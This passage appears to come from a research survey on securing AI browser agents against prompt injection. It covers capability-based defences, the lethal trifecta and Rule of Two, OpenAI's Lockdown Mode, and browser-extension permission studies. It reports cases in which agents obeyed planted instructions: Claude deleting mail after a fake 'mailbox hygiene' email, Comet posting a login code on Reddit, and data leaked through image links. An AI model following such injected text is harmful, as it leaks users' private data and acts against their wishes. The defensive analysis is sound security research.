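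In a companion benchmark of 27 models, those built for cheap, high-volume use attempted the harmful action about 60% of the time on average when the planted text presented it as part of the user's task, compared with 19% for the flagship models. Developers who choose a cheap model and rely on the frameworks' defaults therefore take a considerable risk.

The frameworks leave authorization to the developers who use them, who can add approval steps. But a list of available tools isn't a capability in Hardy's sense, because it doesn't tie the right to use a tool to a particular object. For example, giving an agent permission to issue refunds leaves the amount and the recipient up to the model.

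ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacker that learned from its refusals. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, though ten is a very small sample. ScopeGate compares calls with a list written by an operator, so it isn't a capability system. Of the systems here, AgentCap comes closest to Hardy's design, although its sample token covers transfers from an account rather than a payment to one person. In practice, whether some code checks the values in each call matters much more than whether the system is called capability-based.

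### Plans that depend on the content

All of these designs work best when the request contains everything needed to plan the task, as in "Send my last three emails to Sam." With "do what Alice's email says," the assistant has to read the email before it can plan. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks required the planner to see untrusted data before choosing its next step. The share was over 40% for banking and Slack tasks.

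Many of these tasks are sensible, though some may be a bad idea. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a software issue and discovers that the issue depends on another. A helpful agent would read both. The page has changed the agent's task, much as a prompt injection does, but the two cases differ in who wrote the text and how far the task has moved. A system that forbids every such change will be safe but rather unhelpful.

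AgentDojo probably understates this problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks whose steps change as the agent works. Under attack, GPT-4o without defences completed about half the tasks on both benchmarks. With most defences, it still completed more than 50% of tasks on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defence left it well below the undefended model.

Follow-up requests are difficult for a similar reason. The assistant could clear untrusted text from its memory before each one. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the assistant would then forget the earlier work.

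### Vague requests and the people who write policies

Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous and treat vagueness as a separate problem. That is reasonable, because OAuth grants too much access even for a clear request to pay Bob $100. But vagueness still determines how much a request-based system can protect. If a user says "sort out my bills", somebody has to decide which bills to pay, how much to pay and from which account. The assistant could restate its plan for the user to confirm. This replaces many small approvals with one larger one, which the user still has to read properly.

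A person or a model also has to write the rules. FIDES and AgentCap need developers to label data and set policies, while Progent and PAuth have a model do this for each task. Rules written by people can be too strict. In a small test by *aiAuthZ* (2026), a list of approved payees reduced the completion of ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The software enforcing the list also blocked seven calls that served the attacker. But no attack had succeeded against the two models tested even without the software, so on balance it made them less useful in that test.

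Rules can also be too loose or incomplete. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. The checks stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo, but one planted calendar event got through because the check was weaker than the written rule. In another case, the agent sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this, so the software had no rule to enforce.

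Software can catch some mistakes in a policy before anyone uses it. AgentCap's analyser found that a customer service agent could never delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. The analyser can't determine whether the developer was right to trust a particular source.

### Agents that click on screens

A policy can check the recipient and message when an agent calls a "send email" tool. But an agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks and types, and a click at a particular position could open a menu or delete an account. Progent doesn't cover these agents. CaMeL seems even less suitable, because its design withholds the screen's contents from the planning model.

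In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got around this by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. A plan might have the agent find and click the button on a cookie notice if one is visible, and otherwise continue. While the plan runs, a quarantined model identifies what is on the screen and the interpreter follows the matching branch, but nothing on the screen can add a new branch.

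These plans are long, averaging 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of a typical plan goes unused because it covers situations that don't arise. Few users will want to read that much code before a simple task such as changing a font, although in principle they could inspect the plan before it runs.

The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and reported that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks without the protection. With it, the system solved 62 within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The 57% figure therefore depends on being able to pick the successful plan out of five. This may be possible when editing a document, but not when sending emails, because a user can't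 take back the wrong ones.

The results depended more on planning ability than on the model that processed the screen, so they should improve with newer planners. A single attempt may still fail if the planner doesn't predict what will appear on screen.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because a click doesn't carry enough meaning for a policy to evaluate. This leaves the agent open to an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, and an agent whose plan includes dealing with cookie notices will click on it and arrive at the attacker's site while following its plan exactly. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first, but they found attacks that defeated both. Stealing money this way would be harder, since the attacker would have to mislead the agent at several steps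 of a plan written for that task.

Browsers have an advantage over desktop programs here. Prismata disables the parts of a page that a task doesn't need, and ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, a request to post a comment has a clear meaning whatever the agent clicked to send it. But ceLLMate relies on the site's developers to describe what each request does, and nobody has yet shown how to write its policies reliably from a user's ordinary request.

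## The case for keeping sensitive access away from the assistant

Capability systems have to make judgments about every request, including what the user meant and which values to trust. Removing access altogether, as the most restrictive of the five views proposes, avoids most of these judgments. If an assistant that reads strangers' text can't open the user's mailbox, an attacker who takes full control of it still can't steal the mail. The mail is also safe from theft if the assistant can read it but has no way to send anything out, however badly the model behaves.

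### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an assistant is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can send the data to that attacker. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. Willison distrusts products that try to detect attacks instead, because catching 95% of them is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

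He had seen this kind of attack work against more than a dozen products, including Slack and ChatGPT. Once someone demonstrated a leak, the makers usually fixed it by closing the route the data had taken, which removed one of the three elements. But no maker can do this for people who connect tools from several companies. Even a single email tool can supply all three elements, since strangers can write to the inbox and the assistant can send from it.

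Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), partly inspired by a Chromium rule for writing safe code, turned the idea into a rule for developers. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session until researchers can reliably get models to detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties resemble Willison's but are broader.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
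| Input | Content an attacker could control | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Communicating externally in a way that could leak data | Communicating externally or changing state |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Start a new session, or have a person or another reliable check supervise |

"Changing state" means altering something, such as deleting a file or making a payment. In Anthropic's test with the fake "mailbox hygiene" email, Claude deleted messages but sent nothing out, so the trifecta doesn't cover the attack. The Rule of Two covers it because it includes changing state, which is why Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers*.

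A later update to *New prompt injection papers* describes a problem with Meta's diagram, which marked any pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things could do harm without any private data, for example by posting abuse on an open forum. Meta has since changed the diagram, and it describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

The exception for supervision is a bigger weakness, because it brings back the approval prompt. Meta admits that users may confirm a warning blindly. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89% of the commands. Meta hopes that automated oversight can eventually do the supervising, but a check that misses 11% of dangerous commands is much weaker than removing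 the access.

### Logged-out browsing and separate profiles

The simplest way to withhold private data is to leave the assistant logged out. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent didn't use existing cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. According to OpenAI's launch material, which Willison quoted, it couldn't log in to an account without the user's specific approval. The attack on Comet would have failed in such a mode because the assistant would have had no open Gmail session to read.

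In its notice retiring Atlas, OpenAI lists support for account logins among the replacement's improvements. OpenAI advises people using ChatGPT's agent to enable only the apps a task needs, avoid sensitive logins and log out afterwards. This is good advice, but it relies on users to remember to do what a logged-out mode does automatically.

A separate browser profile is a more durable way to keep sensitive accounts away from the assistant. Each profile has its own cookies, so a user can give the assistant one with no logins and use another for mail and banking. Meta gives a similar example, a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox with no saved sessions. That assistant can read any page and fill in forms, but an attacker could steal little beyond what the user typed in the request. However, an assistant without logins can't check an order or make a booking with a saved account,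 and the protection weakens as soon as the user logs in to something in the assistant's profile for convenience.

### Read-only assistants and blocked images

Making an assistant read-only removes its ability to click, type and send. Firefox's AI mode works roughly this way. But a read-only assistant may still leak data through its answers. When an answer includes an image from the web, the user's browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain private text. A link can do the same if the user clicks it.

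Developers therefore restrict which addresses an assistant can open or display, though several have overlooked a way out. Willison describes three cases:

- Claude's chat assistant could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. However, it could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and a researcher used its choice of links to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the ability to follow those links.
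- Salesforce blocked images from unapproved domains in its Agentforce product, but one approved domain had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list and limited its agent's links to trusted addresses.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, which sounds harmless. But the messages could contain external images, so data could leave when the user opened one.

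Willison still thinks the assistant's ability to send data out is the easiest element to remove, because the assistant can keep reading private files and outside text. He is probably right that users would lose less this way. But these cases show that developers have to find every route by which data can leave, including those not obviously meant for sending it.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, is the most complete attempt to close these routes in a mainstream product. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

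OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT read stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. A stored page may still contain planted instructions, but opening it sends no request to the page's owner, so private data can't leak through the web address. The setting also disables agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from retrieving web images or downloading files for analysis, and prevents code it writes in its Canvas editor from using the network. People can still upload files themselves, but they lose up-to-date pages and most of ChatGPT's agent features.

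Connected apps are harder to handle. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything that a malicious outsider might be able to see. That is sensible, because a comment in a shared document can carry stolen data just as an email can.

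OpenAI doesn't promise that leaks are impossible, and the setting has gaps. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, and users can turn it off for a single chat, which they will be tempted to do whenever they need a live page. It also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so a chat with the setting off might still draw on private details from earlier chats.

Willison (2026) liked OpenAI's Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgment. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings can't robustly stop a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, but it puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some network features because the industry hasn't fully dealt with their risks.

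### Advice against using agentic browsers

Some experts advise people not to use these products yet. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in a University of Washington announcement of the study that found several assistants could read across origins. He warned that even fairly savvy users shouldn't trust an agent in a browser that holds the credentials for their email or bank. Using an agent in a browser without those credentials would avoid much of this danger.

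The researchers viewed Brave, Edge and Firefox more favorably because their assistants could do so little, and that judgment is already out of date for Edge. A recommendation based on missing features has to be checked again after every major update.

The research firm Gartner told companies in December 2025 to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists several reasons besides prompt injection, including agents that book the wrong flights, company data sent to AI providers' servers, and employees who have the browser complete their security training. Gartner expected mistakes by agents to remain a concern and thought cautious organisations might need a longer ban.

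Gartner doesn't appear to have revised this advice. Palo Alto Networks' *Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026) summarises Gartner's later research on these browsers, which give employers more control. Gartner expects 25% of organisations to add one to their remote-access tools by 2028, up from about 10%. The forecast suggests growing demand for managed browsing, but it doesn't withdraw the recommendation to block AI browsers.

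A ban is also hard to define. Gartner's definition covers any browser with an AI sidebar and the ability to act for the user. The technology site Thurrott pointed out in *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future* that Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, meets this definition. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because AI had already spread throughout companies. Blocking Comet does nothing about a suite assistant that reads email from outsiders while it has an employee's full access. Still, a temporary ban blocks one route and gives a company time to work on the others.

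### Whether models are now good enough

Meta's rule applies only until models can reliably resist prompt injection, and Anthropic has evidence that models are getting closer. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, where a safety check reviews the agent's actions.

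Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious package, which then steals the data itself. The result is also weak evidence about attackers who can practise beforehand, as the retrained version of Shade did before it beat Opus 5. Better models may justify relaxing the rule for low-stakes accounts, but there isn't yet a good reason to abandon it for a company's payroll.

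### Answering a supplier's email

Suppose a supplier emails a company about an unpaid invoice, and an employee tells the assistant to answer from the company's files. The assistant has to read an outsider's email, search private records and send a reply. If the email contains planted instructions, the reply might include the prices the company pays a competing supplier.

Meta's example of an email assistant suggests how to remove each element. To remove untrusted content, the assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, but a supplier's account can be hacked. The employee could instead read the email and type the question into the assistant. The company would lose automatic handling of the inbox, but the assistant could still search internal files, which is probably the slower part of the job. Even then, those files may contain old invoices and contracts that the supplier wrote. The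 assistant would have to exclude those or get only the facts it needs from them, such as a payment date in the accounts.

Without access to private data, the assistant could thank the supplier and promise that someone will look into the question. This keeps the data safe from theft, but the employee still has to find the answer.

The remaining option is to stop the assistant from sending email. It reads the email, searches the files and writes a draft, which the employee checks and sends. Letting the assistant reply only to the original sender wouldn't be enough, because the sender may be the attacker. The employee has to notice a price that doesn't belong in the draft or a false promise of early payment, and the program must not load external images in the draft. For an office with a few such emails a day, this seems the best option, since checking a short draft takes less time than writing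 one. A company with thousands a day would lose most of the benefit of automation.

### Splitting the task between sessions

The main objection to this view is that many valuable tasks need all three elements. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts business agents, which often have to read customers' emails and suppliers' documents. Meta also concedes that some popular uses fit its rule badly, such as background jobs where nobody is available to approve their actions.

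Defenders of the rule reply that a task can need all three elements without any one session having them. The supplier's question could go through two sessions:

1. One session reads the email but has no access to company files and can't send anything. It fills in a form with an invoice number and a choice from a short list of questions, such as "When will you pay?"
2. Ordinary code checks that the form is valid and that the invoice belongs to this supplier.
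3. A new session receives the form but never sees the email. It looks up the payment date in the accounts and sends the answer to the address on file.

Planted instructions can still cause wrong entries in the form, but they can't fit into an invoice number. If the first session passed on a free-text summary instead, the summary could contain the instructions, and the split would give little protection. The short form therefore provides much of the safety, but it also limits what the system can do. If a supplier's email explains that half the delivery was damaged and proposes a discount, that information won't fit the form, so an employee has to deal with the email.

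Meta also allows some changes within a session. An agent may research a topic on the open web and then switch to internal files, as long as it loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to them. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web is still in the agent's context. This would suit an employee who wants to compare market prices with the company's costs, since the answer can stay inside the company.

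Either approach fails if the assistant's memory carries text across the boundary. The Washington researchers describe a page that instructs an agent to post the user's bank number on its next visit to Reddit. The agent might ignore the instruction at first but store it without its source, then obey it later. A new session therefore needs an empty memory as well as an empty chat, which means giving up some of the personalisation that makers advertise.

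## Whether declared permissions limit abuse: evidence from extension studies

Most of the five views limit an assistant's access in some way, and browser extensions are the closest thing to a long trial of such limits. Chrome has had a permission system for extensions since 2009, and researchers have examined well over 100,000 extensions since then. Declared permissions are fairly good at containing the damage when an attacker takes over an honest developer's extension, but they do much less to stop a developer who wants the user's data.

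### Permissions as damage control

Firefox's older extensions ran with all of the user's privileges, so any of them could read and write files or start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed fewer privileges. The paper was mainly concerned with hostile websites exploiting bugs in extensions written by well-meaning developers. It proposed giving each extension only the privileges it needs, and isolating the parts that interact with web pages from the parts that hold those privileges. Google adopted this design for Chrome.

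For *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 random ones by hand, and built attacks to confirm the flaws they found. Forty of the 100 extensions had flaws. In 27, an attacker could take over the core, the part that holds the permissions. The researchers sorted these 27 by what the attacker would gain.

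| Severity | What the attacker would gain | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| High | Access to pages on every website | 12 |
| Medium | Private data such as browsing history, or access to particular sites with important personal data | 8 |
| Low | Access to particular sites without sensitive data, or ways to annoy the user | 3 |
| None | No permissions | 4 |

Without the permission system, all 27 would have given an attacker the browser's full privileges. Permissions therefore greatly limited what an attacker could do in 15 cases, but in the other 12 the attacker could still read and change pages on any site. Carlini and colleagues recommend permissions as a second line of defence, which seems right.

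The researchers had expected developers who wrote insecure code to be careless about permissions too, but found no sign of this. The 27 vulnerable extensions requested permissions slightly less often than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. This is encouraging because a developer who can't secure a program may still be able to limit its access.

Isolating an extension's parts worked less reliably. The researchers examined 61 extensions whose page scripts had no serious flaw to see what an attacker could do if they took over those scripts. In 38% of the extensions, the attacker could make the core use some of its permissions for them. More than a decade later, Lee and colleagues found much the same mistake in agentic browsers, where trusted programs accepted too much from the processes that display pages.

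Fixed bans would have prevented more of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues calculated that banning two unsafe ways of loading code would have removed 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores, without permanently breaking any of the 100 extensions. Chrome adopted a slightly stricter policy, partly because of this study.

The study excluded malicious extensions because stopping them takes "completely different tactics", such as warnings and security scans of the store. Much of the later research is about extensions that take data on purpose, so it tests permissions against a threat they weren't mainly designed for.

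### Permissions that extensions don't use

Permissions can't contain much damage if developers ask for far more than they need. *Verified Security for Browser Extensions* (Livshits, Guha and Fredrikson, 2010) found that many extensions did so. *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?* (Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues, 2022) made the largest measurement, on 136,018 browser extensions downloaded in December 2019.

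They worked out which browser functions each permission unlocks, then searched each extension's code for calls to those functions. They counted an extension as over-privileged if it declared a permission but its code contained no matching call. By this test, 80,470 extensions, or 59%, asked for at least one permission they didn't use. (The share that passed is 39.8% in the paper's abstract but 40.8% in its detailed count.) Of the 18,991 extensions with permission to use the browser's cookie functions, about two-thirds contained no code that called them. The share was similar for the permission to watch network requests.

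An earlier study by Felt and colleagues found that only 14.7% of 1,000 extensions were over-privileged. The studies' different samples and tools may explain part of the gap, so it isn't good evidence that developers started requesting more unnecessary permissions.

The 59% also includes many harmless mistakes. The most common unused permission was "tabs", in 56,463 extensions. An extension needs it to read details such as a tab's address and title, but most other tab functions work without it. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suspect that many developers don't realise this. Their search could also miss calls that a developer had disguised or that the extension generated while running.

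A bigger problem is that the test doesn't detect excessive access to websites. An extension that declares only host permissions passes automatically, even if it requests access to every page on the web when its only function is to tidy up one news site. Host permissions are often the most important ones for private data.

The researchers also found 13,217 extensions with code for functions they had no permission to use. Chrome usually blocks such calls, but an extension's script running inside a page can inherit a permission that the user gave to the site. If Alice has let a weather site see her location, an extension running on that page can get it too, without declaring this access in its manifest.

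All of these figures predate Manifest V3. When the researchers downloaded a new set of extensions in March 2021, none used it yet. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study in 2025 or 2026, so the current share of over-privileged extensions is unknown. The nearest recent figure, reported by Kantra (2025), is Cybernews's finding that 86% of the top 100 Chrome extensions request high-risk permissions at installation. But high-risk permissions can be necessary. A password manager, for example, can't fill in login forms without access to login pages.

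### Honest extensions also need broad access

If malicious extensions asked for noticeably different permissions from other extensions, a store or a user could use the permissions list to spot them. Hsu and colleagues compared 226,762 extensions with no known problems to those Google had removed for malware or policy violations, and to 184 with known security flaws.

| | No known problem | Policy violation | Malware | Security flaw |
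|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of interface permissions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Number of host permissions at the 75th percentile | 1 | 3 | 198 | 2 |
| Most common host permission | All sites | A Google search domain | A Google search domain | All unencrypted sites |

Malicious extensions do ask for more, but mostly for the same interface permissions as everyone else. The surprising result is about websites. Access to all sites is the most common host permission among extensions with no known problem, yet it isn't in the top ten for malicious ones. Those tend to list Google's domains one by one. Hsu and colleagues suggest that their developers want to avoid the in-depth review that Google gives to requests for broad access. (The pattern is partly due to one set of 1,130 removed extensions that all had such lists.)

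A store that banned extensions requesting access to all sites would lose many legitimate ad blockers and translation tools and still miss a lot of malware. Limiting an extension to named sites isn't necessarily safer. Gmail was the second most common host permission among the malicious extensions, and few sites hold more private data.

Permissions can still stop harmful code. Hsu and colleagues found an extension called G-Eye that had the same code as a malicious extension. G-Eye lacked two of that extension's permissions, so the harmful part of the code couldn't run. An update that added those permissions could activate that code.

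Permissions are a weak warning sign, and the store's review process and user ratings don't make up for that. Malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update, and users rated them about as highly as other extensions. More recently, Olsson (2026) wrote in *Time Is of the Essence* that malicious extensions routinely survive review for months or years. Attackers increasingly vary the code and developer names across a campaign, so Olsson looks for groups of extensions that receive updates in similar patterns.

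### Where the data goes

An extension's permissions describe what it may read, but a user also needs to know where the data goes. Xie, Kasi Murali and colleagues (2024) investigated this using Arcanum, a modified version of Chromium, on the 113,099 extensions in Chrome's store that they could download and install in August 2023. Arcanum marks chosen parts of a page as private, tracks them as an extension copies, shortens or encrypts them, and records whether the extension stores them or sends them out.

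The researchers made test accounts with fictitious data on Amazon, Facebook, Gmail, Instagram, LinkedIn, Outlook and PayPal. They recorded one page from each site and replayed it to every extension. Each extension ran for 60 seconds after the page had loaded, and nobody clicked anything.

Of the 113,099 extensions, 3,028 (2.7%) stored or sent private information. Together they had up to 144 million users, or fewer if some people had installed several. About two-thirds took nothing more sensitive than the page's address or domain. But 202 took content from inside the pages, including 46 that took the text of emails and 49 that took credit card information. Fewer than one in ten of the 202 had 1,000 users or more.

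The true number is probably higher, because an extension that waits for a click before collecting data would have gone undetected. But when the researchers checked 100 of the flagged cases by hand, they found that in about 6% the data sent out might not have been sensitive.

Xie and colleagues didn't try to determine whether the developers meant any harm, and many probably didn't. Extensions can send user data, including email, to outside servers without anyone having planned to steal it. For example, 149 of the flagged extensions contained a performance-monitoring library that sends the address of every page the user visits to the library's maker. An extension from an academic fact-checking project sent all the marked information on all seven pages to a university server.

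Users would have had trouble finding out about the data collection. Of the 40 flagged extensions the researchers examined closely, only 14 disclosed the collection in a privacy policy, eight had a clear description in the store, and none had both. One extension with over 80,000 users offered to find business contact details when the user clicked, but collected LinkedIn profile information automatically.

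The permission list wouldn't have helped either. An extension that only changes a page's colors needs permission to interact with everything on the page, and any extension can send requests to outside servers. A spelling checker that works entirely on the user's computer can therefore have the same permissions as one that uploads every email. *DeDup.js*, an earlier study, found over 1,000 active extensions that redirected users' queries to outside servers without the users noticing.

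This gap is more serious than unused permissions. Even if developers removed every permission their code doesn't use, an extension that needs to read mail could still send that mail anywhere.

### Permission creep

An extension can gain more access after installation if an update requests it. Chrome's main safeguard is to disable the extension until the user agrees, which can drive users away. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes losing those users within a few days of such an update, compared with about 700 uninstalls on a normal day. Developers who have seen this happen have a good reason to start by requesting every permission that might be useful later.

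Unused permissions let an extension expand what it does without any prompt. For example, if it already has permission to read cookies but no code that does so, an update can add the code. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues think this may be one reason developers request too many permissions. If so, Chrome's safeguard against growing permissions encourages developers to ask for them before they are needed.

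There is very little data on how often extensions add permissions. Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020), in *You've Changed*, analysed 922,684 extension versions collected over six years, but they were looking for extensions that had turned malicious, and found 143. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) describes an archive of 289,000 extensions, also collected over six years. Researchers could use collections like these to count the permissions added from one version to the next, but no such count seems to exist. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues repeated their measurement after six months and found little change, but six months is too short to reveal much.

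Hsu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In February 2023, 59.5% of the extensions in the store had never been updated, so their permissions can't have grown. But these extensions averaged 1,974 users, compared with 30,708 for those that had been updated, so most users have extensions whose permissions could have grown.

An extension can also change owners without changing its permissions. The developer of The Great Suspender, which saved memory by suspending unused tabs, passed it to a new owner in 2020. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the attacks of 2021, with malicious code that stole data. The security site Browser.lol explains that someone who buys an extension gets all of its users and the access they have already granted. A check that looks only for new permissions would not alert those users to the change.

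Attackers can also take over an extension without buying it. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into approving a fake app in Google's real sign-in window. The approval let them publish a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension, and two-factor sign-in didn't prevent this. Every browser that updated the extension during the next 25 hours received the malicious version, according to Browser.lol, which cites Cyberhaven's analysis. Singh and colleagues report that it stole Facebook access tokens.

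*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out that a hijacked extension's existing permissions limit what the hijacker can do. However, someone who controls the publishing account can still ask users for more permissions. The limit from existing permissions is the protection Barth and colleagues intended. It helps a lot if the extension works only on one unimportant site, but not much if it works on every site.

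Attackers sometimes leave an extension clean for years before adding spyware through an update, as Malwarebytes describes in *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices*. Someone who checked the permissions and reviews before installing one of these extensions would have found little to worry about.

### How much of this applies to assistants

Extensions that request too many permissions come from a very large number of developers, many of them confused or in a hurry. A few large companies make the best-known assistants, and their security teams can work out which permissions the assistants need. But the usual test for unused permissions wouldn't reveal much about an assistant. Its code uses the same functions to read pages and click buttons for every task on every site, so it could pass the test even with access to the whole web.

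Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the permissions an assistant needs depend on the user's latest request. A manifest written once for all users therefore can't show which of the permissions it declares are excessive.

Legitimate assistants need broad access even more than legitimate extensions do, so broad access isn't a sign that an assistant's developer is dishonest. The access can be unsafe even when the developer is honest.

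The gap about where data goes also applies to assistants, but researchers would have to measure it differently. Xie and colleagues could learn a lot from replaying one ordinary page from each site, because an extension's code largely determines where it sends data. But where an assistant sends data can depend on what it has just read. Comet posted a one-time login password on Reddit because a comment contained instructions to do so, a leak that a test using ordinary pages would have missed.

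Such a test would also flag a lot of normal behavior. Assistants that run on their makers' servers have to send page text there to answer a question, so Arcanum would probably flag most of them. The closest existing study is *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), which audited ten of the most popular AI search assistants available as Chrome extensions. It examined tracking, profiling and personalization, which mainly concern what the makers do with data rather than what a stranger's web page could make the assistant send.

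Permission creep will probably take different forms in AI assistants than in extensions. Google is unlikely to sell Gemini to an anonymous buyer, but unknown developers still publish AI-themed extensions, and *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) documents some that are malicious. Updates can also still be hijacked, as happened to Cyberhaven even though it was a security company. The more ordinary risk is that the maker adds features. Copilot in Edge went from being unable to operate websites to operating them within months, and because it was part of the browser, it had no manifest that an update check like Chrome's could compare. A maker can also replace the model on its servers without updating anything on the user's computer.

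Vendors will probably fix known flaws faster in assistants than developers have in extensions. Hsu and colleagues followed 184 extensions with known flaws, and at least 78 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later. Perplexity had a first, incomplete fix for Comet two days after Brave's report.

The 2012 review by Carlini and colleagues is the most relevant study because it concerns legitimate software that an attacker takes over, but its result is probably too optimistic for assistants. Permissions helped considerably in 15 of the 27 vulnerable extensions because those extensions had narrow access. An assistant with permission to work on every site starts in the table's worst category. It would get the same benefit only if its access were limited to the sites or actions each task needs, and if software outside the model enforced that limit.

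### What researchers could measure

The most useful study would repeat the 2012 review for assistants. Researchers would assume that an attacker controls the model, then run the same realistic tasks at three levels of access: all sites, sites the user has chosen, and only what the task needs. They would record which private data the attacker could read and which of it the attacker could send out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did part of this when they tested what seven products could reach, but they compared different products. Varying the permissions of one assistant would show how much protection those permissions add.

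Researchers also need to know how much access people's tasks require. For a few weeks, volunteers could let an assistant log which sites it was allowed to use and which it needed, without recording their contents. If a typical task needs two sites and the assistant has access to every site, users would lose little from narrower permissions. The study should also count failed tasks and extra prompts, because measuring safety alone would favor an assistant that can't do anything.

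Researchers could trace where data goes by combining Arcanum's tracking with planted instructions. They would mark private data in test accounts and give each assistant the same tasks on clean and hostile pages. This would separate data sent to the assistant's maker from data that reaches an attacker. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues already tests whether assistants write private data to the wrong site. A broader version would include leaks through web addresses and images, and leaks within a single site. Running it on every major release would also produce the long-term record that extension research lacks.

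A large drop in the data an attacker can take, with most ordinary tasks still working, would be strong evidence for narrow permissions. If most of the tasks people care about need both private data and a way to send it out, even well-chosen permissions will leave the main route for theft open.

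## Whether removing powers works: evidence from Manifest V3

Developers can request the powers they want through permissions, but Google has also removed some powers from all extensions. Manifest V3, its current set of rules for Chrome extensions, replaced Manifest V2 over several years. Extensions can no longer run code that reviewers could not see. But they can still read and change pages on the sites they have permission for, and malicious extensions continue to use this access to steal private data.

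### The changes

Before Manifest V3, Google was already fighting malicious extensions by reviewing extensions in its store and limiting how people installed them. Cronin (2019), who worked on Chrome's extensions team, reported in *Improving Security and Privacy for Extensions Users* that malicious installations had fallen 89% since early 2018. But Cronin also wrote that review alone couldn't catch all abuse, so the platform had to change too.

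The simplest change is the ban on remotely hosted code. Under Manifest V2, an extension could download code from its developer's server and run it, so a reviewer might approve a harmless package that later did something else. Manifest V3 requires all of an extension's code to be in the package. It also bans "eval", a function that runs text as code, because developers could otherwise download code as text and run it.

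Manifest V3 also changed how extensions filter network traffic. Ad blockers used an interface called Web Request, through which Chrome sent them the details of each request a page made, including any private data. The extension then told Chrome whether to allow, block or change the request. The Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019) explains that extensions using the replacement give Chrome rules in advance, such as one to block requests to an advertising company's domain. Chrome applies the rules itself, so the extension doesn't need to see the requests.

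Manifest V3 also replaces background pages with service workers, which start in response to events and stop when idle, whereas background pages could run for as long as the browser was open. The main purpose was to save memory and processing time, but the change also makes it harder for malware to keep running.

Finally, Google wanted to give users more control over which sites an extension can access. Google (2018) announced that users could restrict this access from Chrome 70 onward. It also planned a stricter default. When Howard (2020) asked in *A question about &lt;all_urls&gt; host permissions in MV3* how the new rules would affect a shopping extension that covered over 4,000 retailers, a Google employee replied that a newly installed extension would get access to a site only when the user clicked the extension, unless the user chose to allow more.

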